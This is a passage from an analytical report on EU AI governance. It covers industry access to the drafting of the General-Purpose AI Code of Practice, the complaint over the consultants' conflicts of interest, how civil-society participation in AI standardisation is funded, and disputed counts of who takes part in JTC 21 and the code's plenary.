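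The Commission rejected the charge of favouritism. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Kroet, in the Euronews report *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, that all participants had the same opportunity to engage "through the same channels". That was true of the plenary, the working groups and the surveys, but not of the workshops, which the AI Office had designed as an additional channel for one group.

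The evidence on the workshop minutes is weaker. Providers spoke under the Chatham House rule, which lets people use what they hear but not reveal who said it. To compensate, the AI Office promised in writing to give all plenary participants high-level minutes. Unnamed sources told Corporate Europe Observatory that participants never received them. Carvalho's correspondence shows that by February 2026 the Commission held five documents containing workshop minutes, but not which workshops they covered or who had received them at the time. If the sources are right, the AI Office broke its promise, and the other participants had no way to answer the providers' arguments to the chairs.

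More serious allegations concern the last weeks of drafting. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote on 30 June that the Commission had given a few leading US companies bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. Paul Nemitz was a director at the Commission until that year, and Amin Oueslati works at The Future Society, a non-profit focused on AI governance, so both may have been well informed. But they cited no document or witness for the claim.

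The timetable suggests that providers probably learned what was in the finished code at least a day before other participants. Euronews (2025) saw an internal document about a Commission workshop intended to persuade companies to sign, where they would discuss the final code and the benefits of signing it. Taylor Wessing's timeline puts the provider workshop a day before the joint closing event. CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy, reports in *European Commission faces pressure as deadline nears for AI Code of Practice* that the two-day programme included copyright provisions the organisers had not previously disclosed. Whether some providers had read the code weeks earlier is unproven.

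The human-rights organisation WITNESS criticised a "closed-doors process conducted with industry" in *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*. This criticism fits what others reported about the workshops, but WITNESS gave no details that would independently confirm those reports. It nevertheless considered the final code more balanced than the earlier drafts. According to CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation*, two members of the European Parliament who followed the AI Act's implementation, Brando Benifei and Michael McNamara, acknowledged that lobbying had put the drafters under considerable pressure but thought they had still balanced the demands of industry and civil society.

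Companies could also influence the code outside the workshops. Google raised its concerns with the Commission in a private meeting in January 2025, and Google and Microsoft sent lobbying papers to national governments. The US government's mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to oppose the code. Most importantly, a provider could refuse to sign. Meta announced in February 2025, months before the text was final, that it would not sign. A civil-society group could make no comparable threat, since the code would still work if it withdrew. Equal numbers of workshops would have made the procedure fairer, but providers would still have had more leverage.

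### What Article 56 requires

Article 56(3) gives model providers a more direct role than other participants. The AI Office inferred that providers, as the "main addressees" of the code, should have their own workshops. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told Corporate Europe Observatory that this arrangement could look like a compromise, because the AI Office had included civil society without being legally required to and had given providers direct access in return.

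The article does support treating providers differently, but not favouring industry as a whole, because it gives other companies the same supporting role as civil society and academia. The drafting process separated model developers from everyone else. European firms that build products on other companies' models had no access to the provider workshops either, and in March 2025 the chairs planned an additional workshop for them too.

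Article 56 says that the AI Office "may" invite providers, but does not specify how. The AI Office therefore did not have to hold private workshops, and it could have held equivalent meetings with civil society from the first draft onwards. The unequal schedule was lawful on an ordinary reading, but it was the AI Office's choice. A complaint is stronger if it relies on what the AI Office promised in its call, such as the minutes, than on a right to equal treatment, which the article does not contain.

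Defenders of the procedure also point out that providers were a small minority. Google complained to the Commission that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers, and Caroli put industry as a whole at roughly 20% of participants. This would be a strong reply if participants had voted on the code, but they did not, so having more people in the plenary did not give civil society more power over the text. Influence depended more on how well a participant could explain a problem to the chairs and respond to their doubts, which is much easier in a small workshop than through a list of questions ranked by popularity.

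Caroli had a better argument for involving providers closely. If the code's drafters ignore whether companies can carry out its measures, companies will choose another way to comply and the code will achieve little. The developers also know things the chairs need to know, such as how long a safety test takes and which staff can perform it.

Nemitz and Oueslati replied that the Commission could fall back on its power to impose common rules. In their view, officials who treated big companies' signatures as the measure of success had encouraged those companies to bargain with them. Caroli's argument justifies technical meetings with developers, but it does not explain why civil society had to wait until the final round for its own workshop, or why the AI Office would need to withhold minutes that named nobody.

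### The complaint about the consultants

The AI Office used a 2022 framework contract to hire a consortium to support the drafting and help the chairs handle more than a thousand submissions. The French consultancy Wavestone led the consortium, which also included the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank.

Insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory that the consultants prepared meetings, communicated with participants and collected their questions. They said the consultants also reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. If so, this was the consultants' most sensitive task, because someone who summarises a long submission decides which arguments a busy chair will notice, and could weaken a proposal without editing the code itself.

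Wavestone, Intellera and CEPS all had links to model providers. Microsoft selected Wavestone in 2023 to help French companies adopt Copilot, its generative AI assistant, and gave it a "Partner of the Year" award at the end of 2024, when Wavestone was already working for the AI Office. Intellera had belonged to Accenture since April 2024. Accenture described itself as a key partner of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, among others. CEPS's corporate members, who pay between €15,000 and €30,000 a year, included Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

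Earlier press reports said that Wavestone had no model providers among its clients. Even if this was true, a consultancy that other companies pay to install Microsoft's AI still benefits when Microsoft's AI products sell well.

The two campaign groups said they would file a complaint with the European Ombudsman on 4 June 2025. According to Kroet's *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, they argued that Wavestone and Intellera had a direct commercial interest in the rules on general-purpose AI and that the Commission should have rejected the firms. The Commission's tender conditions excluded bidders with conflicting interests that could harm their work. The EU's Financial Regulation has a similar test, which is met if an interest puts impartial performance at risk. The groups therefore did not need to prove that a consultant had distorted a summary, and they offered no evidence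 that one had.

It is less clear whether the links meet that test. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management who has studied conflict-of-interest rules for the European Parliament, told the campaign groups that the Commission has wide discretion in hiring consultants and that business ties do not automatically amount to a conflict. He thought the arrangement was "not illegal" but could be problematic for democratic reasons. He also wanted to know whether the consortium had declared its ties and whether the Commission had checked them. The Commission had asked bidders to disclose conflicts of interest, but their answers are not public.

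According to the complainants' account in Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025), the Commission did not reply to the investigators before they published their report and had not answered their follow-up questions by early June. Wavestone declined to describe its tasks, citing its customers' privacy. Intellera and CEPS did not respond. The Commission holds the contract and the consultants' progress reports, which could establish what the consultants did. Carvalho also asked for these documents. The Commission took more than two months to give him a substantive reply, in which it asked him to limit his request to 15 documents. He later received several batches of files.

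No outcome of the complaint has become public. The sections on integrity and contracts in the European Ombudsman's *Annual Report 2025* do not mention it, but they cover only selected cases. The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* reports three ongoing AI inquiries that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho described in spring 2026, and the complaint is not among them. She may have closed it without an inquiry or dealt with it without publicity.

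Earlier cases suggest that even a full inquiry might have changed only future contracts. In 2020 the European Ombudsman warned the Commission about giving policy work to firms with a stake in the market concerned. After complaints about a February 2022 contract for a study of merger decisions, the Ombudsman found no grounds for further inquiries but examined the Commission's revised guidance on conflicts of interest and promised to keep monitoring it.

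### How the code is to be updated

The AI Office must review the code at least every two years, so the first review is due by July 2027. The office can start earlier if the technology or the risks change, or if experience with the AI Act warrants it. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had included the chairs' ideas about reviewing the code in an appendix of recommendations to the AI Office.

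Civil society has no defined role in updating the code. In its guidance on signing, the European Commission says it will share any updated text with the signatories "for their consideration" and invite them to sign it. It mentions no plenary, public draft or comment period. It also says the AI Office may propose a "streamlined process", which could mean fewer rounds of consultation than in 2024 and 2025. Article 56(3) would still let civil society support the work, but the AI Office would decide how.

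Signatories have set up a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to apply the code consistently, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. By September 2026, 21 companies had signed the whole code, and xAI had signed only the safety chapter. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that the taskforce met for the fourth time on 17 July 2026 and discussed model safety, systemic risk and copyright. The taskforce does not amend the code, but companies that discuss problems with the code with the AI Office several times a year will arrive at the review with a shared list of them. Civil-society groups will need to prepare their own list.

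Mistakes in the code are difficult to correct between reviews. A member of the European Parliament complained to the Commission that the code exempts providers in some circumstances from keeping information on energy use up to date, although the AI Act requires it. The Commission replied that it could only judge whether the code as a whole was adequate and could not amend it. Ombudswoman Anjinho opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act*). She asked the Commission to explain why it could not assess individual parts (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*). The member had also asked the Commission to approve the code through an implementing act, but the Digital Omnibus has since removed the Commission's power to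 do so.

WITNESS has asked the Commission to involve civil society and academics in the code's next update, and to update its three chapters separately. Separate updates would let small organisations concentrate on the chapter they know, although three processes at once would be harder to follow than one.

The Commission was more open when it began work on a later code about marking and labelling AI-generated content. In November 2025 it brought AI companies, civil society and researchers together in the same workshops. It then put the minutes and the list of participants online (European Commission, *First working groups convened to advance Code of Practice*, 2025). The AI Office could do the same when it reviews the general-purpose code, without any change to Article 56.

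## Who pays for civil-society participation

Companies pay for the experts they send to JTC 21, while civil-society organisations have to raise the money. Their chances of doing so depend largely on whether they are among the four Annex III organisations, which receive yearly EU grants. Other groups rely on foundations, small fellowships for individual experts and whatever they can spare from their own budgets.

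### EU grants to the Annex III organisations

EISMEA, an agency of the European Commission, manages these grants and expects to choose one partner for each of the four interests. Its *Call for proposals to conclude a Framework Partnership Agreement* (2025) requires an applicant to be a non-profit body based in the EU, with statutes that commit it to representing the relevant interest in European standardisation. The applicant also needs a mandate from national non-profit organisations in at least two-thirds of the member states (18 of the 27). Applicants representing consumers, the environment or social interests must be independent of industry, but those representing small firms need not be.

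Few of the other groups in JTC 21 could meet these conditions. A children's rights charity, for example, would probably have to rewrite its statutes and collect mandates in 18 countries. It would then compete with ETUC for the single place reserved for "social interests".

The European Commission gave the Ombudsman the yearly averages in the table below. They cover all of each organisation's standardisation work, and the Commission did not say how much goes to AI. The last column applies EISMEA's indicative percentages to the €5.8 million available under its *Support to organisations representing Small and Medium-sized Enterprises (SMEs) and societal stakeholders* (2026), a call open only to the four organisations.

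| Organisation | Type of grant | Yearly average | Indicative share of the 2026 budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBS (small firms) | Action | €1.65 million | 35%, or €2.03 million |
| ANEC (consumers) | Operating | €1.37 million | 30%, or €1.74 million |
| ECOS (environment) | Operating | €833,000 | 25%, or €1.45 million |
| ETUC (workers) | Operating | €366,000 | 10%, or €580,000 |

An operating grant contributes to an organisation's general running costs for a year, while an action grant covers only the costs of a defined project. Applicants for action grants must list their subject areas in advance and rate, from 1 to 5, the priority and resources they will give each one. An operating grant supports a broader work programme, which should make it easier to move staff time to AI when a committee's timetable keeps changing or several drafts arrive at once.

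The two kinds of grant also cover different shares of an organisation's costs. In March 2025 the EU reimbursed 95% of eligible costs under operating grants and 85% under action grants, according to EISMEA's *Call for Proposals* (2025), a set of questions and answers for applicants. On eligible costs of €100,000, an organisation had to find €5,000 elsewhere under an operating grant or €15,000 under an action grant. It may hold both kinds of grant but cannot claim the same cost twice.

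Both kinds of grant can pay for technical work on standards, legal and technical studies, training for experts, and information for members. But an operating grant supports only one organisation's work programme. A national consumer association that joins its country's mirror committee usually needs its own funding.

The four organisations first sign a two-year framework agreement, which allows EISMEA to invite them to apply for yearly grants but does not oblige it to award any. The 2026 budget was only about 0.5% higher than the €5.773 million offered in the 2025 call, which EISMEA announced in *The EU continues to support EU standards* (2025).

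### Fellowships for individual experts

StandICT.eu, an EU-funded programme, pays individuals to work on standards for information and communication technology. It is open to experts whose organisations have no EU grant. According to StandICT.eu's *Open Calls fellowship programme*, a long-term fellowship pays up to €10,000 over at most nine months, for example to convene a working group. A short-term fellowship pays up to €5,000 over at most three months, for example to comment on a draft. One person can win several fellowships, worth up to €50,000 in total over the programme's three years.

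Applicants must live in an EU country or a country associated with Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. They also need experience in developing standards and deep knowledge of their subject. A discrimination lawyer who has never worked on a standard may therefore not qualify for the funding they would need to start.

The programme has supported many experts with small sums. Its previous edition set aside €2,925,000 for fellowships over three years, according to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects. It funded 342 of 961 applications, 66 of them on AI, according to StandICT.eu.

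In 2026 the programme made JTC 21 a priority. StandICT.eu's *Open Call 2* describes a round that closed on 24 April and focused on the subjects in the Commission's request for high-risk AI standards. The round funded 78 of 143 applications with €675,953, an average of about €8,700. Of the fellowships, 34 concerned AI.

Very little of this money seems to have gone to civil society. Associations accounted for 1% of the 78 fellows, or one person, whose association could be a trade body. Small and medium-sized businesses, IT consultancies and large companies together accounted for 59%, and universities and research institutes for 23%. The published shares add up to only 90%, so the rest may include a few more people from civil society, and some of the academics may argue for public-interest positions. But because the programme rewards experience in standardisation, it will mostly fund the kinds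 of people who already do that work.

The round also came too late to help with the substance of the first standard, EN 18286. StandICT.eu usually takes about 35 days to evaluate applications, so successful applicants would have heard around the end of May, about two weeks before the Formal Vote on the standard closed. The fellowships could still help with later drafts.

### Project grants and foundation money

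The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had also used action grants to help civil society and small firms take part in AI standardisation. It cited one project, number 101140954, but did not name the recipient or give the amount. Without these details, readers of the reply cannot judge how much this support was worth to civil-society groups.

A grant meant to widen participation may go to a standards body and never reach a civil-society group's budget. In 2023, only CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, the third European standards organisation, could apply for €11.4 million from the same EU programme. DevelopmentAid's *Support to Standardisation Activities Performed by CEN, CENELEC and ETSI* (2023) lists 26 topics, including the involvement of under-represented stakeholders in ETSI. But ETSI does not write the standards the Commission requested for the AI Act. It is unclear whether the project cited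 to the Ombudsman came from this call.

Foundations have paid specifically for consumer groups' work on AI standards. The Mercator Foundation funded a joint project by ANEC and BEUC from 2022 to 2024, according to ANEC's *Ongoing and past projects*. The European AI & Society Fund, which distributes money from foundations, then paid for ANEC's AI task force. The task force's members came from Austria, Bulgaria, Cyprus, Germany, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain. They first met in Brussels in April 2025 for training and discussions with the AI Office and CEN-CENELEC staff.

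ANEC also obtained funding for a public training session in October 2025, and produced a checklist for it to help judge whether a draft AI standard protects fundamental rights. ETUC reported that the session included a case study on AI in financial services. The checklist may be the longest-lasting result of this funding, because other organisations can use it to prepare comments after the grant ends.

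ANEC has since received a further €118,800, announced in the European AI & Society Fund's *€1.8 million to sustain 14 public interest organisations redirecting AI*. The money is meant partly to bring in AI technologists. This matters because, as ANEC tells newcomers, some organisations employ people who understand AI systems, but many have to hire an outside expert to represent them. ANEC suggests that they also try national ministries, private foundations and StandICT.eu for funding.

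### Money for work on the code

Groups that worked on the code of practice had fewer funding options, and there is no public sign that the AI Office offered to pay for their time. The usual funding sources for standards work did not fit, because the activities EISMEA lists for the Annex III grants concern European standards and StandICT.eu supports work in standards bodies.

Foundation money may have filled part of the gap. The European AI & Society Fund's *New grantees start work to put social justice at the heart* lists a grant of about €45,500 to BEUC for a project called "Making the AI Act work for people". BEUC later commented on the code's third draft, and the grant may have paid for some of that work, though the fund intended these grants to support the Act's implementation in general.

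Meetings were online and the drafts were free, but staff time was still a cost. Ten working days on each of the three drafts, at €400 a day, would have cost an organisation €12,000. The AI Office did pay the consultants who helped run the process.

### What one expert costs

No public figures show what it usually costs a non-profit to have one expert follow two of JTC 21's five working groups for a year, so this example uses assumed figures. If the expert costs €88,000 a year, including employer contributions and a share of office costs, and works 220 days, each working day costs €400.

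| Item | Assumption | Days | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two working groups | One day a week each, for 40 weeks, including reading and drafting | 80 | €32,000 |
| Plenary meetings | Two a year, each four days plus one for travel | 10 | €4,000 |
| National mirror committee | One day a month, for ten months | 10 | €4,000 |
| Coordination | Reporting to members and agreeing comments with allies | 10 | €4,000 |
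| Travel and hotels | Two trips at €1,500 | | €3,000 |
| National membership fee | Some countries charge less or nothing | | €1,000 |
| **Total** | | **110** | **€48,000** |

The expert would spend half the working year on one committee. One day a week for each group is reasonable, because Working Group 3 alone had seven documents in progress in November 2025, on subjects from bias to the robustness of neural networks.

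The average fellowship of about €8,700 would cover 18% of the annual total, or roughly 22 days' work if none of it went on travel. The maximum of €50,000 over three years would cover about a third of the €144,000 needed. A fellowship can therefore pay for comments on one draft or supplement a salary that somebody else pays, but it cannot fund a post on its own.

ETUC appears better able to pay for the expert, who would use about 13% of its average grant of €366,000. But following all five working groups on the same assumptions would take 230 days, more than one full-time job, and cost €96,000, about a quarter of the grant. The grant also has to support ETUC's work on every other kind of standard and its contacts with members. If it has risen to the indicative €580,000, following all five groups would use about 17% of it.

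The result depends mainly on the price of a day's work and the number of days. If each working group took half a day a week, the yearly total for two groups would fall to €32,000, and an average fellowship would cover 27% of it. If the organisation had to hire a consultant at €700 a day for all 110 days, the total would rise to €81,000, and the fellowship would cover 11%. Salaries vary between member states, but flights and hotels for a plenary in Copenhagen cost much the same for everyone.

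### Gaps between projects

Groups outside Annex III have no standing EU grant for standardisation, so organisations such as 5Rights and Algorithm Audit must repeatedly persuade funders that standards deserve money. This is difficult because an organisation may have little to show for its first year except comments on a draft it is not allowed to publish.

Project money can also end well before a standard is finished. The Mercator project ended in 2024, before JTC 21 finished any of the standards the Commission requested. ANEC planned for its task force to work through 2025, but most of the standards were still unfinished in October 2026. At €4,000 a month, the expert in the example would have cost €164,000 over the 41 months between the Commission's first request and the citation of EN 18286. ANEC's latest foundation grant would cover about 30 of those months, if ANEC spent it on nothing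 else.

Delays are expensive for companies too, but a company that expects to sell AI systems in Europe has a commercial reason to keep paying. A foundation may move on to another subject before the work is finished. *Inclusive AI governance* (2023), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, found that most of the experts interviewed saw prohibitive barriers to meaningful civil-society participation, including the time commitment, the opacity of the process and the dominance of industry. It suggests widening eligibility for EU grants, supporting more civil-society experts through StandICT and creating a support hub.

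### Dependence on the Commission

The Commission finances the Annex III organisations, writes the standardisation requests and decides which standards to cite. An organisation that wants to criticise a weak request or oppose a citation may therefore have to confront its main funder. The grant rules give some grounds for concern, because applicants must align their plans with the EU's standardisation strategy, including its aim of global leadership, and EISMEA says the division of the budget may change with "policy priorities and needs". Because the reimbursement rate is 95%, an organisation could also come to depend almost entirely on the grant.

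There is no public evidence that the Commission has used a grant to influence anyone's position on AI standards. The Annex III organisations also criticise the system openly, including in papers addressed to the Commission. The greater risk is that an organisation will avoid a confrontation without being asked to, which outsiders could hardly detect.

In its guidance, EISMEA encourages applicants for operating grants to explain how they will find other donors and reduce their reliance on the EU in the long run, or why they cannot. This is sensible, but the alternatives are limited. Money from AI companies would create a worse conflict of interest and could cost an organisation its eligibility. Foundations are more independent of the Commission, but they choose their own priorities and usually pay for a limited period. A mixture of EU and foundation money, which ANEC has, is probably the best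 protection available.

### Whether EU money covers the costs

In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission cited its 2025 evaluation of the standardisation regulation, which found that EU funding mostly offsets the costs of the Annex III organisations. The Commission added that their funding grew between 2015 and 2023 as their workload increased. Because the reimbursement rate is up to 95%, the evaluation's finding is plausible for the costs it covers: operations, coordination with members, dissemination and reporting.

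The organisations argue that non-profits can take part only with specific funding. ECOS made this argument in a paper about international standards, with the support of ANEC, ETUC and SBS. They also asked member states to set up national schemes to pay for participation in national committees, which the EU grants mostly don't cover.

The two positions are compatible because the Commission's statement covers only money that four organisations have actually spent. It leaves out other civil-society groups' costs, and work that an Annex III organisation never started because it could not afford another expert. In the same reply, the Commission acknowledges that the length of the processes and the cost of participation remain among the main difficulties.

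The limits are clearest in international work. The ISO/IEC committee on AI met in Sydney for five days in October 2025. None of the contributors to ETUC's inclusiveness newsletter could attend in person, so they had to report on the meeting from its documents. The newsletter does not give the reason, but ECOS had warned in a paper nine months earlier that funding was insufficient for meetings around the world.

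## How many participants represent civil society

The figures usually cited put civil society at about one in ten participants, both in JTC 21 (9%) and in the code's plenary (11%). Neither figure is official. The 9% comes from a search of LinkedIn profiles, and the 11% comes from an organisation that did not explain its method.

### Two counts of JTC 21

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) contains the most detailed public count of JTC 21's experts. The campaign group asked the committee's secretariat for a list of participants and got no answer, so it searched LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21". It added people whose involvement others had described in posts and a few whose conference or speaker profiles mentioned the committee, for a total of 143.

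| Type of organisation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others, with no breakdown | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together made up 55% of the list. Corporate Europe Observatory acknowledged that the list was incomplete and it could not confirm everyone's membership, although several insiders thought the list looked accurate. It saw no reason to expect a bias in who mentions the committee online, which is doubtful because consultants who sell advice on the AI Act have a commercial reason to advertise a seat in JTC 21, while civil servants have little to gain from doing so. Such a bias would inflate the consultancies' share by an unknown amount.

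The European Commission did not dispute the proportions when Corporate Europe Observatory raised them. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), dated 8 January, the Commission wrote that the register contained more than 200 experts and that it had no official figures by type. It acknowledged that industry "still represents the majority of participants", but said that experts from societal organisations were clearly more numerous than for other product-safety laws. That may be true, but it is little evidence of balance, because the AI Act is unusual among those laws in covering fundamental rights.

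The European Commission later gave the European Ombudsman a different account, saying that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together make up more than half of the experts. It based this on a questionnaire that JTC 21's Inclusiveness task group sent out on 14 March 2025, which asked about the experts' nationality, gender and the interests they represented. The results are on an online platform that outsiders cannot open, and the Commission did not say how many people answered or how large each of the four categories was.

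### Why the two counts can nearly agree

Corporate Europe Observatory counted people from companies and consultancies, while the Commission counted everyone else. Of the 143 people in the campaign group's sample, 78 came from companies or consultancies and 65 (45%) did not. A majority would have required 72. If seven of the 24 consultants had described themselves as independent, the same sample would have produced the Commission's result, still with only 13 people from civil society.

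The Commission's figure therefore does not refute the complaint that civil society is a small minority. The Commission's description would fit a committee with 9% from civil society and 42% from universities, public authorities and independents, but it would also fit one with 30% from civil society.

Consultants are probably the hardest group to classify. They do not have to declare publicly whose interests they are paid to represent, and Deloitte and Ernst & Young each have several people on the committee. A self-employed consultant might honestly tick "independent" while working mainly for AI companies. Some of the 29 people whom Corporate Europe Observatory did not break down may be public officials, but at least two JTC 21 experts worked for DIGITALEUROPE, a technology industry lobby group, and the report does not show where it counted them.

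Different response rates could also explain the whole gap. Suppose that 110 of 200 experts come from companies and consultancies and 90 do not. If 40% of the first group and 60% of the second answer a questionnaire, 44 replies come from industry and 54 from everyone else. Industry then makes up 55% of the committee but about 45% of the replies. Such a difference in response rates is plausible because people who care about inclusiveness are more likely to fill in a survey about it.

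Corporate Europe Observatory also missed at least 57 of the registered experts. If 36 of those 57 came from outside industry and consultancies, a narrow majority of the full register would have been non-industry, even by the group's own categories. If none of the 57 came from civil society, civil society's share of the full register would have been 6.5%.

New arrivals are a weaker explanation. The survey began about two months after the report, just as ANEC was setting up its task force of nine consumer professionals. If all nine had joined JTC 21 itself, they would have raised civil society's share of the sample from 9% to 14%.

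Some totals for "AI standardisation" are much larger because they include the national level. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) puts the number of contributing experts at over 1,000 across the working groups and the national standards bodies. Dividing the 13 civil-society experts by that total does not give the civil-society share, because Corporate Europe Observatory did not try to identify everyone in the national committees.

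### The national committees

The national committees matter at least as much, because they decide how each country votes. Only a few standards bodies publish their committees' membership. Corporate Europe Observatory examined three, and Kroet's *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report* gives the percentages it found for corporate interests.

| National AI committee | Corporate interests | Civil society |
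|---|---|---|
| France (AFNOR) | 56% | 4% |
| United Kingdom (BSI) | 50% | 2 of 89 members, or 2% |
| Netherlands | 30 of 52 members, or 58% | Fewer organisations than there are branches of Philips |

These figures are stronger evidence than the LinkedIn count because they come from published membership lists. In France and the UK, civil society's share is also smaller than the 9% in JTC 21. But three countries are too few to represent all of CEN and CENELEC's members, and bodies that publish their lists may differ from those that do not.

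### The code's plenary

CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, by Laura Caroli, gives percentages for the kick-off plenary in September 2024. The European Partnership for Democracy, a network of democracy organisations, gives other percentages in *Democracy and Electoral Processes*, its critical comment on the finished code. The table converts both sets into approximate head counts for a plenary of 1,000.

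| Group | CSIS | Out of 1,000 | European Partnership for Democracy | Out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual experts and academia | More than two-thirds | More than 667 | Not given | |
| Industry | 21% | 210 | Nearly half | Just under 500 |
| Model providers | 4% | 40 | Not given | |
| Civil society | Not given | | 11% | 110 |

The two sets of figures cannot both describe the same 1,000 participants, because two-thirds and nearly half add up to more than the whole. European Partnership for Democracy may have counted only organisations, whereas the European Commission's *AI Office received strong interest for participation* (2024) refers to "almost 1000 organisations and individuals". Corporate Europe Observatory reported that the AI Office had approved nearly 400 organisations. The 210 industry participants in Caroli's figures would be about half of those 400, which is close to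 European Partnership for Democracy's figure. If that figure covers only organisations, the 11% for civil society would mean about 44 organisations, not 110. This is a guess, but it fits the numbers better than assuming that one of the sources is wrong.

The 4% figure for model providers is more plausible. Fifteen US companies made up nearly half of the providers invited to the separate workshops, so there were a little over 30 providers, close to the 40 that 4% implies. Google's complaint that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers was therefore numerically correct. But "industry" also includes trade associations and companies that build products on other firms' models. Some of these also want lighter rules, while others want the providers to give them more information.

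Participants also chose their own labels. In the European AI Office's *First Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024), they had to pick the category in which they would "consider" themselves. The options included academia and "other independent expert", both in a personal capacity. A consultant who advises model providers and a campaigner who had applied as an individual could both reasonably have picked the second. A large majority of the participants in Caroli's figures were individuals and academics, but those labels are weak evidence of whose side they took.

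Civil society's share can depend heavily on whether rightsholders are included. CEPIC (2024), an association of picture agencies, reported who had answered the public consultation before the first draft. Of the 427 respondents, 32% came from industry (about 137), 25% were rightsholders (107), 16% came from civil society (68) and 13% from academia (56). With rightsholders counted separately, civil society was half the size of industry. Including them raises its share to 41% and makes it the largest group.

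### What a head count leaves out

Corporate Europe Observatory's head count doesn't establish its claim that "Big Tech" dominates JTC 21. Of the 54 company representatives, nearly a quarter (about 13) worked for US corporations, as many as it found from civil society. More than half worked for European companies, most of which had only one person there. If the largest companies do dominate, it must be through something other than the number of their representatives.

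The statistics don't show how much time each participant spends on the work. Someone who works on a draft every week counts the same as someone who reads it twice a year. An officer in one national AI committee said that about twenty people followed the work and at most five wrote standards. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) argues that experts from small firms and universities, as well as NGOs, struggle to keep contributing, but it bases this on research from 2019, before JTC 21 existed. One non-profit expert needed nine months to get access to the documents.

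Employees of the same company can also coordinate their positions across countries. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for BEUC, recalled experts from different countries defending each other's comments when they worked for the same company. Another expert described people from seven countries who voiced similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager. That account is harder to assess because the expert was anonymous and did not name the committee, and none of the companies named in the report had more than four current employees on the list of 143.

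The first contribution to a draft often matters more than the number of people who comment on it later. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for a long time, said that drafting often starts with a blank page and an open call for text. A company can submit its internal policy, and the closer the standard stays to it, the less the company will have to change. Civil-society groups rarely have such a document to submit.

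The Annex III organisations have no vote, while Microsoft employees regularly head at least three national delegations. The rules require a head of delegation to present the position agreed by the national committee, but the way they present it can still influence the outcome. One JTC 21 expert said that a delegate can abstain in a way that makes everyone else object, or support a proposal so weakly that others notice. Civil society has fewer leadership posts, and the main one, ETUC's leadership of the Inclusiveness task group, carries no power over the drafts.

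Speaking time was scarce in the code's plenary. If 1,000 people shared a two-hour meeting equally, each would have about seven seconds. Forty providers in a separate workshop of the same length would have three minutes each. Caroli predicted in November 2024 that the "true, unfiltered interactions" would take place in those workshops because the providers were such a small part of the plenary. According to Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025), even groups that praised the process as inclusive said that its speed and the technical knowledge it required were barriers. These barriers may have kept many of the people on the list from contributing much.

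### Whether industry should predominate

The Commission does not regard an industry majority in JTC 21 as a defect. It told the Ombudsman that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes "highly technical profiles and industry expertise", and that private companies are the main users of those specifications. It therefore considers industry's role central. It also rejected applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups, because they would exclude the AI providers who know most about the systems.

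People who write a standard on the robustness of neural networks need experience testing them, and civil society lacks technical knowledge. *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) attributes the under-representation of societal stakeholders to a shortage of both expertise and resources.

The critics reply that many of the decisions are not technical. "How can you technically translate human rights into standards?" asked Natalia Giorgi of ETUC. Article 9 of the AI Act requires that the risk remaining after a provider's safety measures be acceptable. Engineers can measure that risk, but they have no special authority to decide how much of it a job applicant should bear, or which test for bias to use on hiring software. Companies also have a financial interest in these decisions, because stricter thresholds cost them money.

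The dispute over the word "risk" supports the critics, because it shows that competent engineers on the ISO/IEC committee on AI had worked for years with a definition unsuited to protecting the public. An expert who worked in both that committee and JTC 21 said that the international definition would have let companies balance people's rights against profit, and that nobody at ISO/IEC had challenged it until JTC 21 had to write standards for a law. The expert was anonymous, but the Commission confirmed that ISO understands risk as a risk to the organisation, whereas the Act is concerned with health, safety and fundamental rights.

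The Commission's review can protect rights where a draft conflicts with the Act, even if industry has most of the seats, and the Commission can cite the problem it caught as evidence. Where the Act leaves a choice open, such as how to measure bias, the reviewers have no legal text to check the committee's decision against, so the balance of interests on the committee matters most.

The need for expertise is a reason to have engineers present, but not a reason for them to outnumber everyone else. Five people who know how to test a system can explain how to do it to a group of twenty as well as fifteen can. An industry majority is easy to defend for decisions about test methods, but hard to defend for decisions about thresholds, exceptions and which groups to compare. Giorgi said that private organisations should not make decisions about fundamental rights at all, and giving civil society half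 the seats in JTC 21 would not resolve that objection.

### Figures that would settle the dispute

The disagreement over numbers, at least, would be easy to end. CEN, CENELEC and the AI Office could publish the following without naming any participant:

- the number of registered JTC 21 experts on a fixed date, by the type of organisation that employs or pays them, with consultants counted under their clients' sector
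- the number of people who received the 2025 questionnaire and the number who answered, with each category shown separately
- hours of attendance at working-group meetings, by the same categories
- comments submitted and accepted, by the same categories
- the make-up of every national AI committee, and how many heads of delegation work for companies that sell AI
- for the code, separate totals for organisations and individuals, and the hours that each category spent in meetings with the chairs

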